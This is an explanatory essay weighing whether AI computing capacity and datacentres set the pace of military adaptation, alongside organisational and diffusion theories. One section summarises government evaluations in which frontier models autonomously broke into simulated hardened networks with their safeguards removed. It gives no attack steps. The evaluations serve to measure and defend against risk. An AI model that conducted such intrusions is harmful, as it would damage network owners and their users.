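# AI Computing Capacity, Datacentres and the Speed of Military Adaptation

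## Compute, datacentres and what it means for a military to adapt

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) requires very large amounts of arithmetic, most of it done by specialised chips. Most of these chips are in datacentres, large buildings that supply them with power and cooling. Armed forces use AI to identify vehicles in drone footage, sort intercepted messages and steer drones over the last stretch to a target. Some officials and analysts conclude that the state with the most capacity to train and run AI will have the military that adapts fastest. They argue that governments should therefore treat chips and datacentres as strategic assets, roughly meaning goods too important to national security to leave to the market alone. Others doubt that a lack of chips is what usually slows an army's adaptation, or think that computing helps only while troops can still connect to it. Judging between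 these views requires some knowledge of the hardware and a more precise definition of "adapt" than the debate usually provides.

### Chips and datacentres

An AI model is a long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as an image or a sentence, to produce an output, such as a label or a reply. The recipe consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done at the same time. An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of work. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions very quickly. The most common type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed for video games. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known GPUs, and Google and Amazon design AI chips of their own. "Compute" is the industry's term for the capacity this hardware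 provides. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers.

According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, cost $34,000 at release. A well-funded drone company could buy several, but developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need tens or hundreds of thousands. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and this concentration is a large part of why governments can consider controlling the supply.

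Chips working together on one problem have to exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacentre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and rows of chillers outside the building release it into the air. The chillers are large enough to show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's figures for sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and the top of that range would power a city like San Diego. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical investment at $29 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

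### Training, fine-tuning, inference and the edge

Training sets the model's numbers. A program shows the model an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Training a frontier model occupies a huge cluster of chips for weeks or months. Developers have mostly kept each run on one site, because spreading it over several adds more points at which the network can fail. A run depends mainly on the links between the chips. Its connection to the outside world only has to carry data in and the finished model out, so it can happen a continent away from any fighting. A model that only has to tell a tank from a lorry, however, has far fewer numbers to set, and one good workstation may be enough to train it.

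Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. The model can already recognise edges and shapes, or grammar, so engineers only need to train it for the specialised task. This may take hours or days, on anything from a single chip to a modest cluster. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The makers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone with enough hardware can run and fine-tune them. A developer without such access can try distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Either way, a military can benefit from a training run that someone else paid for, possibly in a country that would object.

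Inference is running the trained model to get answers. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but the requests keep coming, and a large language model can need several chips just to hold it in memory. Suppliers measure the use of such models in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. If the model runs in a distant datacentre, every request depends on a working link. The distance itself adds little delay. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about a twentieth of a second to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a frontier model at the time of writing took around ten seconds to produce a thousand words. An intelligence analyst waiting for a summary would not notice the signal delay. It might matter for a vehicle steering itself, but the main problem for a drone under jamming is that it may have no link at all.

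Edge computing removes the link by processing data on or near the drone, vehicle or unit that uses the result. Edge chips lack the power budget of a datacentre GPU, according to IEEE's *AI Accelerators*, so their models have to be small. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the modules that Ukrainian firms make for drones. Each combines a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. Devices like these generally do only inference. Their models are trained elsewhere, and a drone keeps an outdated model until someone loads a new one.

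Militaries can also place computing between the distant datacentre and the drone. Clara Kaluderovic's *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (2026), written for the Atlantic Council, divides military computing into four layers: the cloud (computing in remote datacentres, reached over a network), datacentres inside the country at war, rugged servers that travel with brigades and battalions, and chips on the weapons and sensors themselves. Planners who rely on the cloud assume dependable, high-capacity links, while those who put everything on the drone assume no links. Kaluderovic expects most fighting to take place between those conditions.

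### Invention, adoption and adaptation

Arguments about AI and military power often conflate inventing a technology, adopting it across a force, and adapting it against an enemy who responds. Zvook, a Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, illustrates the difference. It listens for drones and cruise missiles with microphones and curved acoustic mirrors, and an AI model classifies the sounds. The invention was a model that could tell a drone's engine from a car's. Adoption meant building enough stations to cover some 20,000 square kilometres and feeding their detections into the maps that air defenders use. Adaptation is the continuing work of teaching the model new sounds as Russia sends different drones.

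A state can be good at one of these and poor at another. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, gives the railway as an example. By the late nineteenth century every major and middle power in Europe had railways and telegraph lines, but only Prussia built the organisations to exploit them in war. Its rivals had the invention but had not adopted it for military use.

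Scholars disagree about how to distinguish adaptation from innovation. In *Military Adaptation in War*, the historian Williamson Murray treats war as an interactive duel, in which adaptation happens during the fighting and innovation happens in peacetime. Drawing on Murray's book, From the Green Notebook's *So You Want to Study Military Adaptation and Innovation?* (2018) points out that innovators have time to think a problem through, while those adapting have little time but get feedback from combat. *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, objects that timing does not reliably separate the two. The US Marine Corps reworked its plans in peacetime partly because long-range missiles had spread to its likely enemies, and the US air force developed strategic targeting in the middle of the Second World War. The article proposes calling adaptation a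 "counter-innovation", a change designed to meet a new challenge, in war or peace.

The objection seems right, and it matters here because China and the United States are both trying to adapt to a war that neither is fighting. Military adaptation therefore means changing equipment, software, tactics or organisation in response to an enemy or a new technology. Responding to a new technology overlaps with adoption, and no definition will fully separate the two. Adapting to an enemy who responds is harder, because a fix that works this month may be worthless the next.

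### The adaptation cycle

The adaptation cycle is the time from meeting a new problem in the field to spreading a working change through the force. Clark and colleagues describe it as a closed loop in which contact with the enemy generates data, engineers use the data to develop changes, and the tested changes go back to the troops before the enemy can react. For a change that involves AI, the loop has eight stages.

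| Stage | What happens | Use of a datacentre |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the enemy | A unit meets something new and notices it | None |
| Data collection | Crews save footage, sound or signals and send them back | Often, for storage |
| Labelling | People mark what each item shows | Some, where an existing model suggests the labels |
| Training or coding | Engineers retrain a model or rewrite software | Heavy for large models; small ones may need only a workstation |
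| Testing | Engineers try the change on unfamiliar data, in simulation and on a range | Some, mostly for simulation |
| Approval | Commanders and officials authorise its use and pay for it | None |
| Distribution | The change reaches every device that needs it | Slight, to store and send files |
| Retraining of troops | Crews learn what has changed | None |

Labelling data can take a great deal of labour. When Ukraine's defence ministry wanted models that could find Russian equipment in drone footage, CSIS reports, it had too few people to label the images, so it drew on volunteers and private companies. Its Avengers team had to write common rules for them to follow. The team also set aside separate images for testing, which showed the same tank in other colours, under camouflage, in a bush and behind an anti-drone net. Test images must not overlap with the training set, because a model can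 do very well on pictures like those it trained on and still fail on a tank covered in branches.

A military can pool some of this work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a secure environment where vetted companies train and test their own models on material that service members collected. In *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a catalogue entry, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks for software to support a similar process: monitor models after release, get data back from the field, retrain the models, compile them for the device's chip, then validate and redeploy them. Compiling is needed because a model trained in a datacentre often will not run on a drone's chip until engineers have converted it.

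The speed of distribution depends on what has changed. Zvook's developers need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new weapon, and then they update the listening stations remotely. Fitting a new targeting module to a type of drone is manual work. For one Ukrainian kit it takes several weeks to a month, although operators can learn the basics of using it in a day. A fix that one unit has found also still has to reach other units. *Adaptation War* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, distinguishes between recognising a problem, identifying a solution and spreading that solution through the institution, and finds Western forces slow throughout this process.

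Many adaptations, such as changing a radio frequency, flying lower or welding a cage over a turret, don't need a datacentre. The argument about computing applies to changes made through software, and its strength depends on how much of the adaptation cycle is spent on computing. Suppose the stages follow one another and training accounts for a share *s* of the total time. Making training *k* times faster then shortens the cycle by the fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*). In a hypothetical twenty-day cycle with two days of training, training ten times faster saves 1.8 days, or 9 per cent. If training took fifteen of the twenty days, the same improvement would cut the cycle to six and a half days. The formula may understate the benefit of more computing, because it doesn't count the time AI can save in other stages by suggesting labels, writing code and running simulated tests. Estimating the true share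 requires evidence from actual cycles.

### Three claims inside one

The statement "the side with the most compute adapts fastest" combines at least three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Later sections test each one.

The necessity claim is that a military needs some training capacity to adapt. This could be true but matter little if the amount needed is so small that every serious military already has it or can rent it.

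The speed claim is that more computing capacity makes adaptation faster. This is much stronger than saying that adaptation needs some computing, because it is true only if a lack of computing is what delays engineers, and still delays them as they get more. A force might need ten chips to adapt but adapt no faster with ten thousand.

According to the denial claim, whoever controls computing capacity can slow others down. Whether they can depends on what the rival can do instead, such as build its own chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad, fine-tune an open-weight model or distil a closed one. Denial could work even if the speed claim is false, provided it pushes the rival below the minimum capacity it needs. If substitutes are easy to find, denial could fail even if the speed claim is true.

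Participants in the debate divide somewhat differently, according to what they think matters most. Some put computing capacity first, arguing that the side able to train and run the most AI will find and deploy solutions soonest. Others, including Clark and colleagues, put organisations, data and industry first. They argue that AI and cloud computing are available worldwide, and that the advantage goes to whoever can turn experience into deployed changes. Still others, including Kaluderovic, put access first, arguing that computing matters only if forces can keep using it while an enemy jams communications links and strikes the power supply.

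## The case that computing capacity sets the pace

### Deptula's argument

Many American communities are resisting new datacentres because of electricity prices, water use and noise. In *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk*, a May 2026 Washington Post article, David Deptula argued that the country's military power depends on building them quickly. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, expects future wars to require long-range weapons, advanced aircraft, satellites, missile defences and autonomous systems, along with the data infrastructure to connect, train and sustain them. He thinks planners too often ignore this data infrastructure.

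Deptula's main concern is speed. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that success will depend on whether a side can "sense, decide and act faster than an adversary". That takes huge quantities of intelligence, logistics and targeting data, and enough computing capacity to train AI on all of it. Deptula concludes that the nation with the best data infrastructure will have a decisive advantage, and that a shortfall could be catastrophic. He thinks China could easily double its datacentre capacity by 2030, though it would still trail the United States. His evidence is China's record of building other things, including thousands of miles of high-speed railway since 2008.

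The Washington Times (2026) reported from Colorado Springs in April that military insiders and defence executives feared local opposition could slow datacentre construction so much that some critical Pentagon operations would have to leave places that lacked the capacity for them. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), published by the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, compares transformers and copper to the shipyards and car plants of earlier wars. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks makes the strongest claim, that the ability to keep training models determines who leads in autonomous systems and cyber warfare.

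CSIS's *Powering Innovation* makes a broader economic case. It ranks compute among the most important strategic resources of the century and compares it to electricity, which raised productivity in nearly every industry that used it. Datacentres on American soil also keep critical AI under American jurisdiction. But the paper is mostly about innovation and regional growth, and it does not explain how a datacentre would help a brigade adapt.

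Deptula's article has a similar gap. He shows that modern forces need a lot of computing, which is the necessity claim, and then concludes that the side with the most will have a decisive advantage, which is closer to the speed claim. To get from the first claim to the second, holders of this view must explain how extra computing keeps producing extra military ability. They have three candidate explanations: AI labour, abilities that come with better general models, and faster research.

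### A workforce that grows with the hardware

Much of an adaptation cycle is office work, such as reading reports from the front, spotting patterns, writing code and drafting new instructions. If an AI model can do these jobs, each additional running copy is another member of staff. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* says that the number of AI analysts a military can have will be "directly proportional" to the compute it can get.

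The number of AI agents a datacentre can run at once is proportional to the rate at which it generates tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps on its own. If a datacentre generates *T* tokens per second and each agent uses *t* per second, it can run *T*/*t* agents. A cluster that generated a million tokens per second could run 10,000 agents using a hundred each, and a second cluster of the same size would add another 10,000 on the day it opened. An army that wanted 10,000 more human analysts would have to recruit, vet and train them, and could not move them overnight from translating intercepted messages to checking software for flaws.

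*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders, proposes two measures of this workforce. "National Inference Compute" is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. The second measure matters because most American datacentres serve commercial customers. A country with less computing but closer links between its companies and its armed forces might have more of it available in the first week of a crisis.

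A military can also use extra computing on a single problem. Since late 2024 developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and these can complete some tasks only when given longer to reason. Pruet and colleagues apply this to planning. Suppose a supply route looks attractive for eight successive decisions and proves disastrous at the ninth. A staff whose software can reliably evaluate six decisions ahead will take the route. A staff that can look ten ahead will avoid it, and may try to lure the enemy onto it. Improving from six to seven makes no difference, because the outcome changes only when the software reaches the ninth decision. If war contains many traps like this, a modest lead in computing could at some point produce a large advantage. The example's weakness is that looking nine decisions ahead reliably requires knowing roughly how the enemy will respond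 and where its forces are, and extra computing can't fully make up for missing information.

A more general problem with the workforce argument is that twice as many workers do not necessarily produce twice as much. Extra agents help when work divides into independent pieces, such as 50,000 hours of unwatched drone footage, but a ten-thousandth agent adds nothing when an intelligence unit has only forty intercepted messages. People also have to check and approve the results, and their number does not grow with the hardware. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs for AI, enough to write, in one day, several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet when they published in February 2026, they did not think output on that scale had qualitatively changed the foundations of national power. They thought either the models were not yet good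 enough or nobody had found the right way to use them. They compare the second possibility to early factory electrification, when owners simply replaced their central mechanical power with electric power.

Models have improved greatly since February, which weakens the first explanation. The second explanation concerns organisation more than hardware. Freethink's article doesn't help settle the matter, because its opening scenario is invented and it gives no sources for its figures on the speed of AI-assisted strikes.

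### Military abilities that come with better general models

Training a model to write software, plan long tasks and recover from mistakes also teaches it many of a hacker's skills. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, believes that skill in cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements. If so, a country that hosts the leading AI companies gains military abilities that no defence ministry ordered. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at about the same time, so whoever reaches one threshold first will probably reach many first. Developers with enormous computing resources have been the first to reach these thresholds, though better algorithms have also contributed a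 lot.

The AI Security Institute's tests provide the best evidence. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into and work through without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

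The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did. Constantin (2026) gives the median times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

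| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. The institute tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold would have. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The result therefore shows that the models can compromise a hardened network from a favourable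 start, but not that they could stay hidden from, or do lasting damage to, an alert opponent such as a military command. The institute regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more than the range required.

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement in tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

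These tests support the idea that a new general model can bring a sudden gain in a militarily useful skill, but they don't show how much of the gain came from computing. OpenAI might have used more chips, better algorithms or more training on security problems, and testing the finished models can't separate these causes. At $168 for a typical successful run, almost any government could afford to use such a model many times over, which complicates the argument that a country needs huge capacity. The model itself is scarce, so the advantage goes to whoever can train it or get access to it.

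How long that scarcity lasts therefore matters. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the institute's tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber skills, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched predate the large gains of April 2026, so the gap may have widened since. If it hasn't, a rival can download a model in summer that is about as good at hacking as the best closed models of the previous winter, with no safeguards and no training costs.

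Cyber operations may also be an unusually favourable case, because an attack on a computer either works or fails and a developer can run millions of practice attempts with instant feedback. Pruet and colleagues use cyber security as their example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in narrow areas. Nobody can practise commanding a brigade under fire that way, and there is much less evidence that better general models bring that kind of skill.

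### Faster research

The last mechanism works over years. With more computing capacity, a country can run more AI systems as researchers and make discoveries sooner. Those discoveries lead to better weapons or better AI models, and better models speed up the next round of research. On this account, a country that started with a small lead could keep widening it.

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate the stakes. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Their designers would have assumed that nobody could find them, which might no longer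 be true.

Commercial companies are paying for most of this potential. The Pentagon planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the largest cloud companies were spending several times that amount on computing infrastructure. This gives Deptula's view some support, because a datacentre built for commercial chatbots could in principle be used for weapons research.

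Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The answer is unknown, and the experts they quote disagree widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if it lets researchers get good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for substantial acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of it.

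As in the adaptation cycle, speeding up one stage of a weapons programme does not shorten the others. Suppose that half of a ten-year programme consists of analysis and design, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The programme still takes five and a half years, because someone has to build prototypes, take them to sea and wait for the right weather. Software research has fewer such delays, so if AI is speeding up any field, the effect should appear early in AI development itself.

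In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

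The two statements could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, AI could be doing a large share of the work while the overall rate of progress stays the same. A laboratory would then need AI assistance to keep up with others, but its progress would not accelerate. The October report deserves more weight on the question of acceleration, because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while the November statement is an executive's judgement about his own products. The October report also offers some support for the compute-first view, since Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend and the company credited this to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

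Much also depends on whether AI ability grows smoothly with resources. If it does, a country with somewhat less computing has somewhat weaker models, a disadvantage it can tolerate. If ability jumps at certain thresholds, the first country to cross one could gain a decisive advantage from a lead of months, and its rival would have more reason to consider sabotage beforehand. A pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look like a jump, which may explain the Zero Energy results, where one model failed every time and its successor never failed in a completed run. On Irregular's graded challenges, the same change of model roughly doubled the success rate at the medium and hard levels.

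### From better models to stronger forces

Even if more computing produces better models, a lead in models becomes a lead in fielded forces only if the armed forces can use those models. The leading American models belong to companies, which set terms of use and build in refusals. Ma reports that after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such terms, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the middle of a war. The Pentagon must also have enough hardware of its own, or rented hardware cleared for secret work, to run the models at scale. Its reported compute bottleneck suggests that a national surplus does not automatically reach the military.

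A country can also lose its lead in models if it takes longer than its rival to put them to use. Suppose country A has a model *L* months before country B. A needs *F*<sub>A</sub> months to turn it into something troops can use, and B needs *F*<sub>B</sub>. A's head start in the field is then *L* + *F*<sub>B</sub> − *F*<sub>A</sub>. If A is six months ahead in models but takes two years to field the result, while B takes one year, B's troops get the capability six months before A's. If both countries are equally slow, A keeps its six-month lead, though that may matter little for equipment that stays in service for decades. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where the model is itself most of the capability and both fielding times can be very short.

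The case also assumes that the enemy has no easy way to counter a better model. But a model that can find a way into a hardened network can also help the network's owner find and close it first, and the AI Security Institute argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to do this. On a battlefield, the enemy may not need AI to respond, because smoke, decoys and cut cables all reduce what a better model can contribute.

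Finally, the force must be short of what AI supplies. An army held back by a backlog of unread intelligence would gain from more computing almost at once. One that lacks shells, pilots or permission to change its procedures would gain much less, and money spent on the wrong kind of AI capacity can't be spent on anything else. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, and compared a force that can't assimilate it to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

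## The case that organisations set the pace

Several political scientists think that when two militaries have access to the same new technology and only one uses it well, the difference lies mainly in their organisations. If they are right, a country could have the most datacentres and still adapt slowly, because its procurement rules, training schools and senior officers would delay each change.

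### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz (2010) argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that once a state knows about a military innovation, two requirements mostly determine whether it can adopt it. The first is financial intensity, the amount of money needed to buy or build the technology. The second is organisational capital, the ability to change recruiting, training or operations so that the force can use what it has bought. A state's adoption capacity is how much money and organisational capital it has.

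An innovation can require a lot of money but little organisational change, or the reverse. A new fighter jet is very expensive, but a squadron that already flies fighters can adopt it after some retraining. Letting drone crews report faults directly to programmers, who then change the software of weapons already in use, costs little but takes authority away from procurement officials, safety boards and headquarters, who may resist. A rich, long-established military has an advantage with the fighter, while a poorer force with fewer procedures to dismantle may do better with the drones.

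Computing capacity belongs mostly on the financial side of this theory. A state that builds more datacentres has covered more of the cost of military AI, but it may have done nothing to meet the organisational requirement. That requirement is hard to estimate for AI as a whole because AI has many uses. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares it for this reason to electricity or the internal combustion engine, whereas a missile or a submarine has few uses. An army might need little reorganisation to translate documents with AI, but a great deal to let AI direct its drones.

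The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Analysts can roughly count a rival's chips before a war, but *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that many of the qualities defence experts expect to matter most are difficult to define and even harder to quantify. If analysts call a military adaptable only because it adapted, their explanation is circular. To avoid this, they need evidence from before the outcome, such as how long a force takes to approve a software change or whether junior officers can get a failing programme cancelled.

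### What happened with electricity

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies and general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries at once. In an interview with EIG (2024), an American think tank, Ding offered a test for such technologies, using AI and electric cars as an example. He considers AI the more general of the two because advances in AI will transform the electric car industry, while advances in electric cars are not transforming AI.

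*The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024) argues that technological revolutions shift the balance of power towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their economies faster than others do, even if they did not invent it. Ding offers this diffusion theory as an alternative to the standard explanation, which emphasises a country's ability to monopolise innovation in new industries. If Ding is right, the United States could keep the best AI models and still lose ground to a country whose factories, hospitals and armed forces put slightly worse ones to use sooner.

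In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea to armed forces. They observe that the main theories of military innovation deal with relatively narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They expect general-purpose technologies to affect militaries broadly, after a long delay, and partly through improvements in the civilian economy. Their main case is electricity, and their *Supplementary Appendix* gives some of the dates. Armies widely used the electric telegraph in the American Civil War of 1861–65. In 1881 HMS Inflexible became the first warship with electric lighting. The first electrically powered submarine design dates from 1896. When the First World War began in 1914, half a century after the American Civil War, Britain had the world's leading navy, but only about a third of its dreadnoughts, its most modern battleships, had director firing, which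 controlled all of a ship's guns electrically.

AI may spread faster than earlier military technologies. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Laser-guided bombs and early networked battle management spent years in trials or minor roles after they became technically workable. But quick first use does not show that the wider transformation will be quick. Armies also adopted the telegraph early, while redesigning ships and crews around electric power took longer, and the equivalent redesign for AI has barely begun.

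The electricity case also gives the compute-first view some support. Ding and Dafoe expect militaries to gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. For AI, that industry includes datacentres, the engineers who run them and the companies that write software for them. A country with very little AI computing would probably have few such engineers and companies, so its forces would have less to adopt.

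Being first may matter less if rivals can copy quickly. In *Fast Following*, Ryan (2026) argues that lessons in modern war spread within weeks, and that copying, improving and fielding others' proven innovations has become a core military skill. He thinks Western militaries have been slow to develop it.

### Cheaper prediction and the need for judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to nearby civilians is acceptable to destroy the tank. Machine learning makes prediction much less expensive. When the price of a good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper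 bread increases sales of butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that less expensive prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that armies at war may have neither.

They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies its target |
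| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Adaptation often starts with a problem in the right-hand column. When an enemy introduces a new jammer, engineers have few recordings of it. They can move the problem to the left-hand column by collecting and labelling examples, but the enemy then has a reason to change the jammer again. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to happen often. They write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, an astute adversary will try to change the problem. The adversary may also corrupt the data, spread disinformation or exploit moral disagreements in the society it is fighting.

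Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will shrink military organisations, because they expect it to create new work, as guided weapons did. Those weapons allowed smaller forces to hit more targets, but choosing and coordinating the strikes required larger headquarters and better-educated staff. With AI, someone close to the fighting will have to notice when a model's data no longer fits the situation, and may have to reconfigure the system on the spot.

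AI has changed a great deal since they wrote, which weakens part of their argument. They described AI as statistical prediction, but current models also write software and work through long plans, so some tasks in the bottom row are moving towards automation. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that assigned an AI system to build courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for its commander. General knowledge can also help a model reason about equipment it has few pictures of.

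Their point about judgement is more durable, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at planning. Even if a model planned better than any colonel, the right plan would still depend on whether the government would rather lose a bridge or a week. A government could let the model infer that preference, but doing so would itself be a political decision, which officials would have to defend when something went wrong.

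### Adaptation in Contact

These theories are mostly about adopting a technology, whereas the Hudson Institute's *The Quick and the Dead* (2026) is about adapting to an enemy who responds. Clark and colleagues call their closed loop of learning and change "Adaptation in Contact" and propose it as the next revolution in military affairs. A force gains its advantage by changing its software, electronic signatures, equipment or doctrine between engagements. A brilliant decision in battle helps the unit that made it, but the enemy may soon find a countermeasure. A force that can regularly field its next change before the enemy has dealt with the last one has a more lasting advantage.

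The contact can take place outside combat. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an interview on the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark said that Chinese ships and aircraft already test how the United States and China's neighbours respond to aggressive acts short of war. He wants American forces to test Chinese responses in the same way, and occasionally to display tactics they do not intend to use. China has built its forces to defeat the style of precision warfare that the United States practised in 1991 and 2003. If American methods kept changing, Clark argues, Chinese commanders might lose confidence in their plans.

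Clark and colleagues claim that when two forces meet repeatedly, the one that adapts faster can win decisively even if the other is better armed, and they say their report demonstrates this analytically. A simple calculation, separate from theirs, shows how speed could beat firepower. Suppose two forces take turns countering each other. Force A needs *a* days to answer B's latest change, and B needs *b* days to answer A's. A then has the upper hand for *b* days out of every *a* + *b*. If A takes 14 days and B takes 42, A is ahead three-quarters of the time and B is ahead for the rest.

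Suppose also that B normally does *R* times as much damage as A, and that whichever side has the upper hand does *m* times its normal damage. Over a full round, A does more damage than B only if

*bm* + *a* > *R*(*am* + *b*).

If B has twice A's firepower, A comes out ahead when *m* is greater than five, so each change has to be very valuable. If B has three times A's firepower, A cannot come out ahead, however valuable the changes are. In this model, A can overcome B only if A's advantage in speed is larger than B's in firepower.

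The calculation leaves out accumulating losses, which would help whichever side got ahead early. It also assumes that every change is equally useful and that every response cancels it completely. Any model in which speed beats firepower needs some assumptions of this kind, and its result depends heavily on them. *Beyond the Battlefield* describes a different simulation that supports the general idea. In simulated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, how quickly attackers and defenders adjusted their tactics mattered more in the long run than their starting strength. The simulation, which the paper calls an abstraction, modelled damage to infrastructure, so it can't show that the faster-adapting army would win a land battle.

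CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* argues that large quantities of equipment help, but become disruptive only when a thinking army uses the equipment and lets its lower ranks adapt it.

#### The Prussian comparison

Clark and colleagues distinguish two historical patterns to explain why organisation should matter more than invention in this revolution. In the first, one country has a technology that others lack. The United States developed guided weapons and data networks, used them to great effect against Iraq in 1991, and lost much of the advantage as others acquired them. In the second, everyone has the technology and one country organises itself to exploit it. Prussia used railways and the telegraph to concentrate its armies faster than its opponents could react, which helped it win the wars of German unification. Clark and colleagues expect AI to follow the second pattern because they think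 AI and the tools around it are available worldwide.

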